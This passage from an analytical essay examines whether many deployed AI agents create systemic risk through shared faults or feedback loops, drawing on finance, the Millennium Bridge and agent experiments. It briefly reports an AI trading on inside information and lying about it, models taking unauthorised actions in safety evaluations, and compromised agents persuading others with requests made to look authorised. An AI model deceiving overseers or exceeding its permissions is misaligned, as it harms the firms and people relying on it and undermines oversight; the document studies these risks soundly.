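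Shared errors also limit the benefit of asking several models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong tended to choose the same wrong option.

Some of the measured agreement between models comes from the tests themselves. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions they both missed, about twice the rate expected by chance. But a mistake in the answer key would also make models appear to share errors, and on one question all four models in the study chose D although the key gave B. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) studied the errors of 24 models and traced the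 largest pattern, other than differences in overall skill, to a preference for certain answer letters, though most of that pattern came from a single small model.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some correlation would arise even between independent forecasters, because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. The human range comes from a different study, so the size of the gap between models and people is uncertain.

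In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the two best models were the least alike, the reverse of what Kim and colleagues found. Across 62 tasks, the deviations of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12, while correlations among a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. How much protection a second supplier offers therefore has to be measured for each task.

Measurements from calm conditions may also understate the problem. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) simulated several firms that trained trading agents on overlapping data. The risk of simultaneous large losses rose from 39.2% in calm conditions to 79.3% under stress, although the correlation between the firms' positions barely changed. A common stress signal had outweighed the small differences between the agents. None of these studies estimates *p*, the chance of a rare fault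 that disables a whole fleet, because ordinary mistakes on test questions are much easier to count.

### What feedback adds

To include feedback, Nagaraj and Lee let each agent's loss depend on the average loss of the others:

*L*ₖ = *J* + *λ* × (average loss of the other agents) + *ξ*ₖ.

The number *λ*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the others' loss that an agent passes on into its own. Averaging the equation over all the agents gives *L̄* = *J* + *λL̄* + *ξ̄*, where a bar marks an average. The average loss appears on both sides, so the solution is a fixed point, as in the model of bank capital. Solving for it gives

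*L̄* = (*J* + *ξ̄*)/(1 − *λ*).

The multiplier is 1/(1 − *λ*). If *λ* is 0.5, a shared fault that causes each agent an initial loss of 100 leads to a further loss of 50 as the agents react, then 25, then 12.5, and so on, for a total of 200. In the earlier example, the mean rises from 1 to 2 and the tail from 20 to 40.

Without a shared fault, the same feedback raises the average loss without making the fleet riskier. Suppose the agents' own losses average 1 and *λ* is still 0.5. In a large fleet, those losses average out to almost exactly 1 before the multiplier acts on them, so the average loss is about 2 every time, and the mean and the tail are both about 2. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that anyone who calls interaction between agents a systemic risk in itself must explain what the interaction amplifies.

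Their own explanation is that agents may defer to each other more under stress, for instance when time is short or their own evidence is thin. Suppose every agent runs on a different model and there is no shared fault. Own losses still average 1, but *λ* is 0.2 in normal conditions and 0.8 under stress, which occurs 1% of the time. The average loss is then 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 in normal conditions and 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 under stress, for an overall mean of about 1.29. The worst 5% of cases consist of the 1% under stress and another 4% in normal conditions, so the average loss in this tail is (5 + 4 × 1.25)/5 = 2.0. The gap between mean and tail remains however large the fleet becomes.

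The agents in this example share no model, prompt or tool, but they do share an environment that stresses them all at once. The effect is also modest here, with a tail about one and a half times the mean, compared with twenty times for the shared fault. But it grows quickly as deference approaches 1. If *λ* reached 0.99 under stress, the tail would be 21.

Nagaraj and Lee show that dividing the fleet into many groups shrinks the extra risk towards zero, provided that agents interact only within their own group and the groups meet stress independently. With a hundred such groups, the tail in the example would fall from 2.0 to about 1.4, but with five or fewer it would not fall at all. Nagaraj and Lee admit that independent stress is a demanding condition, because a market-wide disturbance reaches every group.

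Nagaraj and Lee call rising deference a conjecture. An earlier experiment by Hansen and Lee found that instructions affect how readily AI traders follow the crowd, but no experiment has yet tested whether stress does.

### The Millennium Bridge

Finance economists often illustrate feedback with London's Millennium Bridge, a 325-metre footbridge that opened on June 10, 2000. Thousands of people crowded onto it, and it soon swayed so violently that some clung to the side rails and others felt sick. The authorities closed it for more than 18 months.

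Danielsson and Shin attribute the swaying to people walking in step. A walker pushes slightly to the left with one foot and to the right with the other, at about one cycle a second, and in tests, sideways vibration at this frequency set off the wobble. If people walk at random, the pushes should cancel out. The chance that a thousand independent walkers fall into step seems close to zero, and Danielsson and Shin presume this is why the engineers, Arup, ignored the possibility. But when a gust of wind moves the bridge, everyone adjusts their stance at the same time, which moves the bridge further and forces a larger adjustment. Danielsson and Shin conclude that, with enough people on the bridge, they will walk in step with probability close to one.

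They also report that when Arup tested the closed bridge, the movement grew only slightly as people were added, until there were 156 of them. Adding ten more made it grow sharply. A later account on the LSE blogs uses this threshold to illustrate financial calm, saying the bridge looks most stable with 155 people on it.

Lockstep was a respectable explanation at the time. The Cambridge engineer Newland (2003), in *Vibration of the London Millennium Bridge*, also considered synchronisation very important. But four days after the opening, the physicist Brian Josephson had already written that the problem had little to do with walking in step and came from people trying to keep their balance, as when several stand up in a small boat.

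Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, argue that Josephson was right. If two walkers put a foot down at the same moment, one pushing left and the other right with equal force, the pushes cancel on a still bridge. If the bridge moves left during the step, one walker's leg becomes more upright and pushes sideways less, while the other's leans further and pushes more. The result is a net push in the direction the bridge is already moving, even though neither walker has changed the timing of their steps.

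Engineers describe this as negative damping. Damping drains energy from a vibration, and here the walkers on average put energy in. With *N* people on the bridge, total damping is

*c*_T = *c*₀ + *Nσ̄*,

where *c*₀ is the bridge's own damping and *σ̄* is the average contribution of one walker, which is usually negative. The vibration starts to grow when the total falls below zero, at a critical number of walkers

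*N*_crit = −*c*₀/*σ̄*.

Belykh and colleagues set *c*₀ at 29,251 newton-seconds per metre in their simulations. A threshold of 156 walkers then means that each one cancels about 188 newton-seconds per metre of the bridge's damping. The formula also explains why the bridge is deceptively calm with 155 walkers. Each new arrival cancels some damping, but the bridge hardly moves until almost none is left.

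To test the theory, they simulated three kinds of walker and added them to the bridge one at a time. The first kind kept to fixed step times and so could not synchronise, the second could synchronise weakly, and the third could synchronise strongly. In every case the large vibrations began when total damping turned negative. Any synchrony came afterwards, as walkers adjusted to a bridge that was already moving. An earlier study of the third kind of walker had supported the lockstep account, with some caveats, but it used crowds of fixed size and so did not track the order of events as a crowd grew.

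Observations from other bridges also count against lockstep as the cause. About 30 bridges have swayed sideways under crowds, but there is little evidence that people walked in step on them. The most definitive study estimated that only 20% of the crowd moved in time with the bridge. When a festival crowd crossed the Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol, instruments recorded two sideways vibrations at once, and neither matched the average walking pace.

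The critical number is much less certain than the formula makes it look. If each walker cancelled half as much damping, it would double to 312. In the simulations, *σ̄* varied widely with the ratio between the bridge's frequency and the walkers', and at some ratios it was positive, meaning that walkers steadied the bridge. *σ̄* also depends on how people keep their balance. Walkers who place their feet according to their speed relative to the moving deck tend to damp the vibration, while those who use their speed relative to fixed ground tend to amplify it. Laboratory experiments give limited support for the second behaviour, and a real crowd may contain both kinds of walker.

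According to ENR's *New Explanation Given for London's Wobbling Millennium Bridge After Two Decades*, Arup repaired the bridge by installing nearly 40 dampers, which increased *c*₀ in the formula. This repair did not depend on how people walked. About 2,000 people then walked across in a test in January 2002, and the bridge reopened the next month.

### What diversity protects against

The bridge still meets Danielsson and Shin's two conditions for endogenous risk under this reanalysis, because the walkers reacted to the bridge and their reactions moved it. But it no longer illustrates the idea that such feedback requires people to act in unison. The Systemic Risk Centre, which also uses the bridge as its example, says crises begin when individuals start to behave harmoniously. On the bridge, the walkers were uncoordinated, and their pushes stopped cancelling out once it moved.

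The bridge also shows a limit of Nagaraj and Lee's result that constant feedback creates no risk. Their agents respond to the average loss of the others, so *λ* doesn't depend on the number of agents, and it is always below 1. On the bridge, each walker adds to a total, so the feedback becomes stronger as the crowd grows. Past the critical number of walkers, even a small disturbance grows with each swing until something else limits it. The purchasing agents are more like the walkers, because the delay depends on their total orders. The factories' spare capacity acts like the bridge's damping.

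Giving each firm a different model would protect those firms from the misread date format, but it would not prevent the shortage if all the models ordered more when deliveries slowed. Some agents would have to wait or order less. The relevant variety is therefore in their response functions, which describe how each system's behaviour changes when the others' behaviour or the shared environment changes. Models with quite different errors may still respond to a delay in the same way, and the correlation between their errors does not show whether they do.

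Diversity also has a mixed effect on faults that spread from one agent to the next. Nagaraj and Lee model an attack that spreads through technical connections, such as shared passwords and tools. If each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average, the attack dies out. An exploit written for one model often fails on another, so diversity lowers that average. But a compromised agent can also ask its neighbours to do something harmful and make the request look authorised. Such a request is written for a task rather than a model, and Nagaraj and Lee see no reason to expect different models to resist it.

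In one example, each compromised agent infects an average of 0.8 others through technical connections and persuades another 0.4. Neither route would sustain an attack alone, but their total of 1.2 is enough for an outbreak that reaches about 31% of a large fleet. This total applies only if an agent persuaded to do something harmful can also pass on the technical exploit. If it can pass on only the request, the attack in this example dies out.

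### Telling them apart in observed data

The right remedy depends on which mechanism is at work, and it may not be possible to tell from records of past losses. In the fleet where *λ* rises from 0.2 to 0.8 under stress, the average loss is 5 in the 1% of cases with stress and 1.25 otherwise. A second fleet, whose agents ignore each other, would have the same average losses if its ordinary losses averaged 1.25 and a shared fault added 3.75 in 1% of cases. If the agents' own losses also vary by the same amounts around their means, a large fleet of either kind produces the same pattern of losses agent by agent. Replacing the common model would remove the tail in the second fleet, but the agents in the first already use different models.

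This is a version of what the economist Charles Manski called the reflection problem in 1993. Nagaraj and Lee took their feedback equation from his work on why members of a group behave alike. Members may influence one another, respond to the characteristics of the people around them, or share an environment. According to *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016), Manski concluded that separating these effects requires very strong assumptions, which are unrealistic in many settings.

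Economists have tried to get around the problem with detailed data on who interacts with whom. If one agent communicates with a second and the second with a third, the third can affect the first only through the second. A change that starts with the third agent can therefore help separate influence from shared conditions. *Empirical Challenges with Peers-of-Peers Instruments in the Linear-In-Means Model* (2026) shows that this approach often works poorly, because in some networks these indirect connections carry too little information. *Peer effect analysis with latent processes* (2025) finds that the effects can be separated in large networks, but only with data that meet demanding requirements, and that shared conditions make the task much harder when the data come from many small groups.

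Nagaraj and Lee suggest that experimenters change which agents can contact each other, or how strongly the interaction rules make them respond, and then observe whether losses change. Simulations allow a similar comparison. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market in which AI agents choose carriers, and prices, capacity and ratings respond to their choices. The agents agreed extremely closely on the first day, before the market had responded, so that agreement came from the models. Whether it lasted depended on the market's rules.

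Evidence about AI in real markets is harder to interpret. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) reports that Meng and Chen tested their combined measure on American investors' reported holdings and found support for it. A combined measure can show that risk rises with AI adoption, but not how much of the rise would disappear if investors used different models.

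The Millennium Bridge footage is ambiguous in the same way. It shows people swaying in time with the bridge, which would happen whether they had set it moving by walking in step or were trying to stay upright after it had started to move. Belykh and colleagues point out that the footage shows heads and shoulders moving together but does not establish that feet did. Arup put controlled numbers of people on the bridge, measured how it responded, and found that walkers add negative damping.

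## Which AI deployments work like a market

Premise 2 holds that widely deployed AI systems meet Danielsson and Shin's two conditions for endogenous risk. The systems must react to something they share, such as a price or a queue, and their combined reactions must change it. Whether they meet these conditions depends more on what they are used for than on the model. If a bank used a model to manage its cash and a school used the same model to teach fractions, only the bank's copy would be reacting to a market.

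### Run or stay

In finance the comparison is literal, because the AI systems trade in the markets the theory describes. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use a game-theoretic model and find that AI amplifies weaknesses the financial system already has, namely leverage (investing with borrowed money), shortages of cash, and opacity. One reason is strategic complementarities, which exist when one participant's action gives the others more reason to do the same. For example, a depositor who withdraws money from a shaky bank leaves less for the other depositors, which gives them more reason to withdraw theirs.

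*AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025) reduces the problem to a firm's choice between running (selling assets and calling in loans) and staying (holding on or buying). Running is a mistake if no crisis follows, and staying is a mistake if one does, so each firm has to predict what the majority will do.

Suppose a fund can sell an asset now and lose 5, or hold it. Holding costs nothing in normal times but costs 30 in a rush, when more than 60% of funds sell. A fund that puts the chance of a rush at *q* expects to lose 30*q* by holding, so it sells if *q* is above one in six, or about 17%. A rush and no rush are both fixed points, because the funds all sell and cause a rush if they all expect one, and all hold if none of them does.

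Suppose a shock leaves the funds with different estimates of *q*, spread evenly from 6% to 30%. About 56% of them sell, which is not quite enough to cause a rush. If all the funds instead rely on one AI system that estimates *q* at the average, 18%, they all sell and cause a rush. After a milder shock, with estimates spread from 0% to 24%, about 31% of the varied funds sell, while the funds that share a system all hold because it now estimates *q* at 12%. The shared system makes the market calmer after the milder shock but causes a crisis after the worse one. This fits Danielsson's view that AI stabilises markets when it decides to stay and amplifies a crisis when it decides to run.

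Whether an AI system absorbs a shock or makes it worse also depends on the system's objective. A system that maximises profit will absorb a small shock, since buying from nervous sellers is profitable, but it will sell into a falling market if its firm's survival requires that. Danielsson argues that supervisors can tell an AI system the rules for a single firm but not what to do for the whole market in a crisis, because nobody knows that in advance. They also can't threaten it with prison or a lost bonus. He cites an experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn in which an AI system was told to make profits and obey securities law, but traded on inside information and lied about it.

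Speed matters because the first firm to sell gets the best price and the last may go bankrupt. Danielsson expects crises to take minutes or hours instead of days or weeks. He suggests that central banks announce in advance the price drop at which they will step in. Trading systems that account for this trigger would gain nothing by settling on strategies that pay off only after a larger drop.

His argument treats AI as a rational agent that maximises an objective, which may be a poor description of a language model following loosely worded instructions. He also reported in December 2025 that people in finance still largely made the decisions, with AI assisting, though firms were moving towards systems that act while a person supervises. So for now, much of AI's effect on markets comes through people who follow its advice.

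### What financial authorities worry about

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) watches for threats to the European Union's financial system as a whole. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report by its scientific advisers (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), matches eleven features of AI with five known sources of systemic risk, such as common exposures and leverage. The ESRB's announcement, *Advisory Scientific Committee publishes report on artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025), picks out five features that might significantly amplify those risks: concentration among providers, similarity between models, difficulty of monitoring, excessive trust, and speed.

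Concentration mainly creates shared faults, since one provider's failure affects all its customers. Similar models can share faults too, but they may also react to news in the same way, which strengthens feedback. Speed gives people less time to interrupt a feedback loop. Excessive trust leads many users to follow the same output, and if they discover an error, they may all abandon it at once. Monitoring problems make shared faults and feedback harder to notice, but don't cause either.

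Cecchetti and colleagues based these matches on their own judgement and did not estimate how large any of the risks are. They also stress that the risks come from how firms choose to deploy AI rather than from the technology itself. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warns that "a list of triggers is not a systemic-risk analysis" and recommends concentrating on the few vulnerabilities behind the triggers. The ESRB's advisers partly do this by linking each feature to a source of systemic risk.

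The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities internationally. In August 2026 its chair, Bailey (2026), warned in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* that the most advanced AI models may change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence across the financial system. The FSB (2026) called this the most immediate concern about such models. According to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, Bailey asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies".

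This worry is mainly about shared faults. A successful attack on a widely used supplier would hit many banks at once even if none of them reacted to the others, although frightened depositors could then create feedback. The letter does warn of feedback in the stock market, where investors have borrowed more to buy shares while optimism about AI has kept prices high. Bailey thinks this could amplify a fall. But that feedback comes from people who own shares in AI companies, and it would exist even if no AI system ever placed a trade.

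### A multiplier for AI trading

Meng and Chen put a number on the feedback from AI trading. They define

*r* = *φρβ*/*λ*′,

where *φ* is the share of institutions that use AI, *ρ* is the correlation between the signals their systems receive, and *λ*′ is the distance a given amount of trading moves the price. The remaining term, *β*, is the strength with which a mistaken price changes the real value of the asset. The multiplier is 1/(1 − *r*), the same form as in Nagaraj and Lee's model.

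The loop starts when AI traders share an error that makes them too pessimistic about a company. They sell, and the share price falls below the company's real value. The low price harms the company, for example by raising its borrowing costs. Developers retrain the systems on data that include this damage, so the next predictions are even more pessimistic. If *β* is zero, the multiplier is exactly 1 however similar the systems are, so shared errors make prices noisier but the loop does not amplify them.

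Meng and Chen estimate *φ* at 0.70, *ρ* at 0.60 and *β* at 0.28, and put *r* between 0.15 and 0.35. The multiplier is then between 1.18 and 1.54, so AI would make extreme losses 18–54% larger. These estimates rest on several doubtful steps. Meng and Chen infer the share of institutions using AI from the growing similarity of investors' portfolios, which AI use is supposed to help explain. They also acknowledge that their estimate of *β* could partly reflect traders learning from prices, with no effect on real values.

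The role of price impact, *λ*′, is also odd. In the model, market makers can partly predict correlated AI trading, which lowers *λ*′, and a lower *λ*′ raises *r*. Amplification is therefore strongest where trades move prices least. In 1987, by contrast, selling caused damage by moving prices a great deal. Meng and Chen describe the fall in price impact as a loss of market depth, but they define price impact as the inverse of depth, so a lower value means a deeper market.

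Their evidence on portfolios is firmer. They collected records of 99.5 million holdings that 10,957 American investment managers reported between 2013 and 2024. On a scale where identical portfolios score 1, the average similarity between two large managers' portfolios rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 in the following years. It reached 0.131 during the Covid-19 crisis in 2020. The overlap between managers' ten largest holdings grew from 38% to 52%.

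Investors' positions did become more alike, which is one ingredient of a spiral. But the timing also fits other causes, such as the growth of index funds. Meng and Chen control for passive investing but concede that their tests cannot exclude every alternative. Their holdings data is quarterly, which is too infrequent to show a spiral that lasts an afternoon. Their figures for price movements within a crash come from their model, not from trading records.

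### What deployed algorithms have done

Algorithms much simpler than today's AI have already caused trouble together. In the week of August 6, 2007, several quantitative hedge funds suffered unprecedented losses. These funds used computer models to buy shares they expected to do well and bet against others. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, could not observe the funds' trades, so they used a hedge-fund database and simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. The simulated strategy lost 6.85% in three days and gained 5.92% on the fourth. A fund that had bought $4 of shares and bet against another $4 for each dollar of its capital would have lost about 27% of that capital before the rebound.

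Khandani and Lo hypothesize that at least one large fund or trading desk sold its portfolio in a hurry, possibly after a margin call, a lender's demand for more collateral. The sales would have moved prices against funds with similar positions, putting them under pressure too. In the published version, Khandani and Lo (2011) dated the start of the trouble to July and found that it lasted until the end of the year. A simulated market-making strategy, which profits by buying what others are in a hurry to sell, also lost heavily that week. They concluded that traders who normally used this strategy withdrew their money starting on August 8, when sellers needed them. Khandani and Lo call these explanations conjectures because they inferred the sales from simulated returns and could not identify the seller.

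The flash crash of May 6, 2010 was much faster. American regulators reported that an asset manager's program had begun selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The manager had set it to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought some of the contracts and passed them rapidly among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. Over 14 seconds these traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The futures price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. The exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

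Both conditions clearly held, but people still dispute the causes. The exchange defended the manager's order as a legitimate hedge that made up a small share of that day's trading. Prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake sell orders that added to the pressure. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every trade in those futures that day and on the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. A test of one of these traders' programs on an ordinary day could therefore have recorded its behaviour correctly without showing that a crash was possible. Cecchetti and colleagues note that flash crashes have so far done limited damage because prices soon recovered and few institutions were involved. They worry that AI could bring the same speed to other parts of finance.

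Feedback can also do harm without a crash. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, when German law already required stations to report their price changes to a public database. In the 2020 working paper *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues used these records to study the software's effects. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they looked for abrupt shifts in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and quicker responses to rivals. Profit margins rose by an average of 9% after a station apparently adopted the software, but they did not rise at stations with no local competitor. In markets with two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted the software and did not change if only one did.

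Of these cases, the two-station result comes closest to comparing a single-system test with a population test. Anyone who studied a station whose rival still set prices by hand would have concluded that the software was harmless. Economists disagree about why margins rose. The programs may have learned that undercutting a rival is unprofitable because the rival responds at once. But Brown and MacKay have shown in a theoretical model that prices can rise because one seller's software reacts faster than another's, even if neither program learns to collude. Assad and colleagues also inferred adoption from pricing behaviour, so they may have misclassified some stations.

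More recent market shocks are harder to attribute to AI. Japan's Nikkei index fell 12.4% in one day in August 2024 after a modest change in interest rates. Meng and Chen interpret the fall as a result of correlated algorithmic trading, but economists at the Bank for International Settlements emphasised investors who had borrowed yen cheaply and rushed to close their positions, much as others had in October 1998. Meng and Chen also cite a 67% jump in the ride-hailing company Lyft's share price that year, caused by a typing error in its results. That looks more like a shared fault, because everyone who acted on the results had the same wrong figure.

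Language-model agents have caused incidents in the outside world. The Record connects the FSB's warning to safety evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, in which advanced models took unauthorised actions against other organisations' systems. These incidents involved a model acting on its surroundings, and they do not establish that agents drove one another into a spiral. Most of the evidence that language-model agents can do so comes from experiments.

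### Tutors, coding agents and hiring screens

A private tutoring assistant barely meets the conditions. It reacts to its pupil and changes what the pupil knows, but this feedback loop doesn't affect other pupils' lessons. A million pupils with better tutors might eventually raise the marks needed to get into university, but that would take years and wouldn't change how the assistant teaches fractions. Its main aggregate risk is a shared fault, such as teaching a million children the same wrong method in one term.

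Coding agents that work on the same software come much closer to a market, because each agent's changes alter the code that the others read. If one agent changes a function to return a time in milliseconds instead of seconds, a second may find its own program broken and change the function back, which breaks the first agent's work again. Programmers have good defences against this. They keep a history of every change, run tests before accepting a new one, and can restore last week's version within minutes, whereas nobody can restore last week's share prices.

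The agents may also share the computers that run those tests, which can create a more serious loop. Suppose the computers can handle 1,000 test runs an hour and the agents need 900. If a run takes too long, the agent gives up and submits it again. If a share *f* of all runs time out, the total load is 900/(1 − *f*) runs an hour. At 5% the load is about 947, which the computers can handle. It reaches the limit of 1,000 at 10% and rises to 1,125 at 20%. Longer queues cause more timeouts, which lengthen the queue further. The length of the queue plays the role of a price, although nobody is buying or selling. A simple rule that makes agents wait longer after each failure would weaken the loop.

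Hiring screens built on one model meet the first condition only weakly. The score a screen gives an application does not depend on what other firms' screens have decided. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, a large aggregate harm that arose without any feedback. Applicants could create some feedback. People whom every firm rejects may send out more applications, and firms that receive more applications may rely more on automated screening. Applicants may also rewrite their CVs to suit the model. These loops take weeks or months, and employers could interrupt them by interviewing some of the people the model rejected.

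### How far the comparison with markets goes

Most AI deployments have no common price. In a financial market, one sale changes the value of everyone's holdings, even those of investors who did nothing. Few other shared conditions affect so many participants so directly. For example, a broken function affects only the programs that use it, and a late delivery only the firms that need the part. But a delay or a queue can still cause feedback among the systems that depend on it, as it does for the purchasing agents.

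Purchasing agents also have no leverage or margin calls. Debt forced LTCM to sell when its managers might have preferred to wait, but a purchasing agent owes nothing to a lender and can let its stock run down for a week. This makes a spiral less likely but still possible. Portfolio insurers in 1987 sold because they were following a formula, not because lenders demanded repayment. A firm that instructs its agent always to keep thirty days of stock has given it a similar formula, and a contract with penalties for late delivery might have the same effect.

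Human users can slow a feedback loop because they take time to read a recommendation, they disagree with one another, and some ignore the advice. Danielsson believes that people stabilise markets because they are more varied than AI systems. In one of Meng and Chen's simulations, a cap on how far investors could rely on AI reduced volatility by 26%, more than any other single measure they tried. But people do not always dampen a feedback loop. In 1987, for example, investors rushed to sell. Cecchetti and colleagues cite research in which people followed AI advice even when it conflicted with the information in front of them, but add that people quickly lose trust in an algorithm once they see it err. Danielsson also doubts that firms will keep their promises to leave a person in charge if automation saves them enough money.

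In other respects AI deployments may be more dangerous than markets. Agents can act faster than anyone can intervene, and stopping them may harm a business that depends on them. Danielsson points out that an exchange can suspend trading, but that shutting down AI systems might cause more disruption than it prevents. Speed does not always make the final damage worse. The flash crash reversed almost as quickly as it began, but a purchasing agent's mistaken orders would take longer to undo, because the factories would already have bought materials and hired staff. Slowing systems down does not always help either. When Meng and Chen simulated limits on trading speed, the fast AI traders withdrew, slower traders could not replace them, and extreme losses grew.

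Copies of a model are also more alike than rival traders were. LTCM's imitators had to guess at its strategy, and each had its own managers, lenders and tolerance for risk. Firms that use the same model start with the same response function, unless their instructions and data change it. Cecchetti and colleagues observe that thousands of companies already use models from a very small number of providers. The similarity does help with testing, because a developer can run many copies together before release, which no regulator could have done with LTCM and its competitors.

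Updates reach all those copies at about the same time. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that disabled millions of Windows computers, and people had to repair each one by hand. (Cecchetti and colleagues give the year as 2025.) The software was not an AI agent, and the computers failed because they shared a fault, which required no feedback between them. But an update to an AI model could also change how every agent responds to a delay or a falling price. Records of how the agents had behaved together would then no longer show how they behave. Trading strategies can also spread quickly, but LTCM's competitors took years to copy it.

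The table applies the two conditions to each kind of deployment. The answers assume that many copies are in use, and they could change with the instructions firms give their systems.

| Deployment | Do the systems react to a shared condition? | Do their reactions change it? | Main aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Yes, to prices and volume | Yes, within seconds | Feedback, with shared errors |
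| Petrol pricing | Yes, to rivals' prices | Yes, locally | Feedback that keeps prices high |
| Purchasing agents | Yes, to delivery delays | Yes, if spare capacity is small | Feedback |
| Coding agents on shared software | Yes, to code and test queues | Yes, but people can reverse changes to code | Feedback and shared faults |
| Hiring screens | Barely | Slowly, through applicants | Shared faults |
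| Private tutoring | Barely | Very little | Shared faults |

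## Experiments comparing AI systems alone and together

In a laboratory, an experimenter can test a model on the same task first alone and then among other agents, to see whether its behaviour changes. Markets rarely allow this comparison, and many experiments do not make it either. They compare AI agents with people, or one group of agents with another.

### Traders that ignored the crowd

Some of the results are reassuring. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a 2009 experiment on herd behaviour, replacing the original 32 finance professionals with language models. Eight traders take turns buying or selling an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each sees the earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70% of the time. A trader herds if it would follow the majority of earlier trades whatever its own signal.

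The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro, and each played all eight traders in its own games. When the price adjusted fully to every trade, the models followed their private signals in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. When the price adjusted slowly, the figures were 97% and 51%. The models never herded in either version. In the first version, they made the same trade on either signal in 9% of decisions, always against the crowd, compared with 19% for the professionals.

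The models went against the crowd because of a mistake. In about two-thirds of their written explanations, they valued the asset from their own signal alone, at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, and ignored what earlier trades revealed about other traders' signals. Two purchases at the start raise the price from 50 to about 84, so an agent that reasons this way will sell even after a good signal. One agent bought after a bad signal when the price had fallen to 15.52, because it valued the asset at 30. Such trades are errors in theory, but they push the price back towards the middle, whereas the portfolio insurers of 1987 pushed falling prices further down.

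In the slow-price version, herding would have been the more profitable choice in 37% of decisions, but the models never herded in those cases. Casting them as profit-maximising professional traders changed little. When Hansen and Lee added a prompt that stated when herding was optimal, the models herded in 47% of decisions, and their expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. The share of decisions in which herding was optimal also rose, to 82%, probably because each agent that joins the crowd makes the list of trades more lopsided for the next one.

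The main weakness of Hansen and Lee's experiment for the present question is that it compares AI traders with humans rather than comparing a model among other traders with the same model trading alone. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a set of slides discussing their paper, the economist Liu points out that the human results date from before 2009 and asks what would count as private information for an AI trader, given that almost everything available to it is public. The eight agents disagreed partly because the experimenters had given them different signals. Real trading agents that read the same news could all sell at once without herding in Hansen and Lee's sense.

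A variation on the experiment produced such a common error. Hansen and Lee changed the colours of the signals so that red meant good news and green meant bad, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then made the wrong trade in every decision. The agents did not need to watch one another to make this error.

### Runs on funds and banks

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper published by the European Central Bank, do include an isolated agent. Their game has 30 AI investors in a fund with 20 others who never act. Each AI investor decides once, without seeing what the others choose, whether to redeem its share for 1 now or stay for a later payment of

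(50 − 1.25*W*)/(50 − *W*) × 2*θ*.

Here *W* is the number of investors who redeem, and *θ* is the strength of the fund's investments, from 0.4 to 1. The fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1, and the investors who stay bear the loss. At *θ* = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody else redeems, exactly 1 if 20 others do, and about 0.79 if all 29 others do. Everyone staying and everyone redeeming are therefore both fixed points, as they are for any *θ* between 0.5 and about 0.77. Redeeming is always better below that range, and staying is always better above it.

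Anand and colleagues tested two kinds of investor. One was the language model DeepSeek R1. The other was a Q-learning agent, a much simpler program that learns by trial and error. It keeps a score for each action in each situation, usually takes the action with the higher score, and occasionally tries one at random. After each round it updates the score of the action it took:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × reward.

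Both kinds of investor, when alone in the fund, switched from redeeming to staying at a *θ* of about 0.5, which is the efficient point to switch. Thirty Q-learning agents together switched at about 0.56. When *θ* was between those two values, all thirty redeemed, although each would have stayed if alone.

The Q-learning agents did much worse when the fund could default. In this version, the investments return 2 with probability *θ* and otherwise nothing, so the average return is unchanged. The agents redeemed at almost every value of *θ*. Suppose *θ* is 0.8 and nobody else redeems, so staying is worth 1.6 on average. Five defaults in a row would cut an agent's score for staying from 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain 1 from redeeming. The chance of such a run starting in any round is about one in 3,000, but training lasts 500,000 rounds. Once the score is too low, the agent seldom stays, so it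 seldom gets the returns that would correct the score. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after the cat that gets burned and never sits on a stove again, even a cold one. The effect does not require other investors, so a lone Q-learning agent might also redeem too early, but they tested a lone investor only without default risk.

The language-model investors handled default risk well but were less coordinated. In the middle range of *θ*, some redeemed and others stayed, even though they all used the same model and prompt. Investors stayed when their written reasoning assumed that everyone would settle on the better outcome, and redeemed when it gave the others even odds of redeeming or prepared for the worst. Danielsson's concern is that firms with the same AI system will all run together, but copies of a single model acted differently in this experiment.

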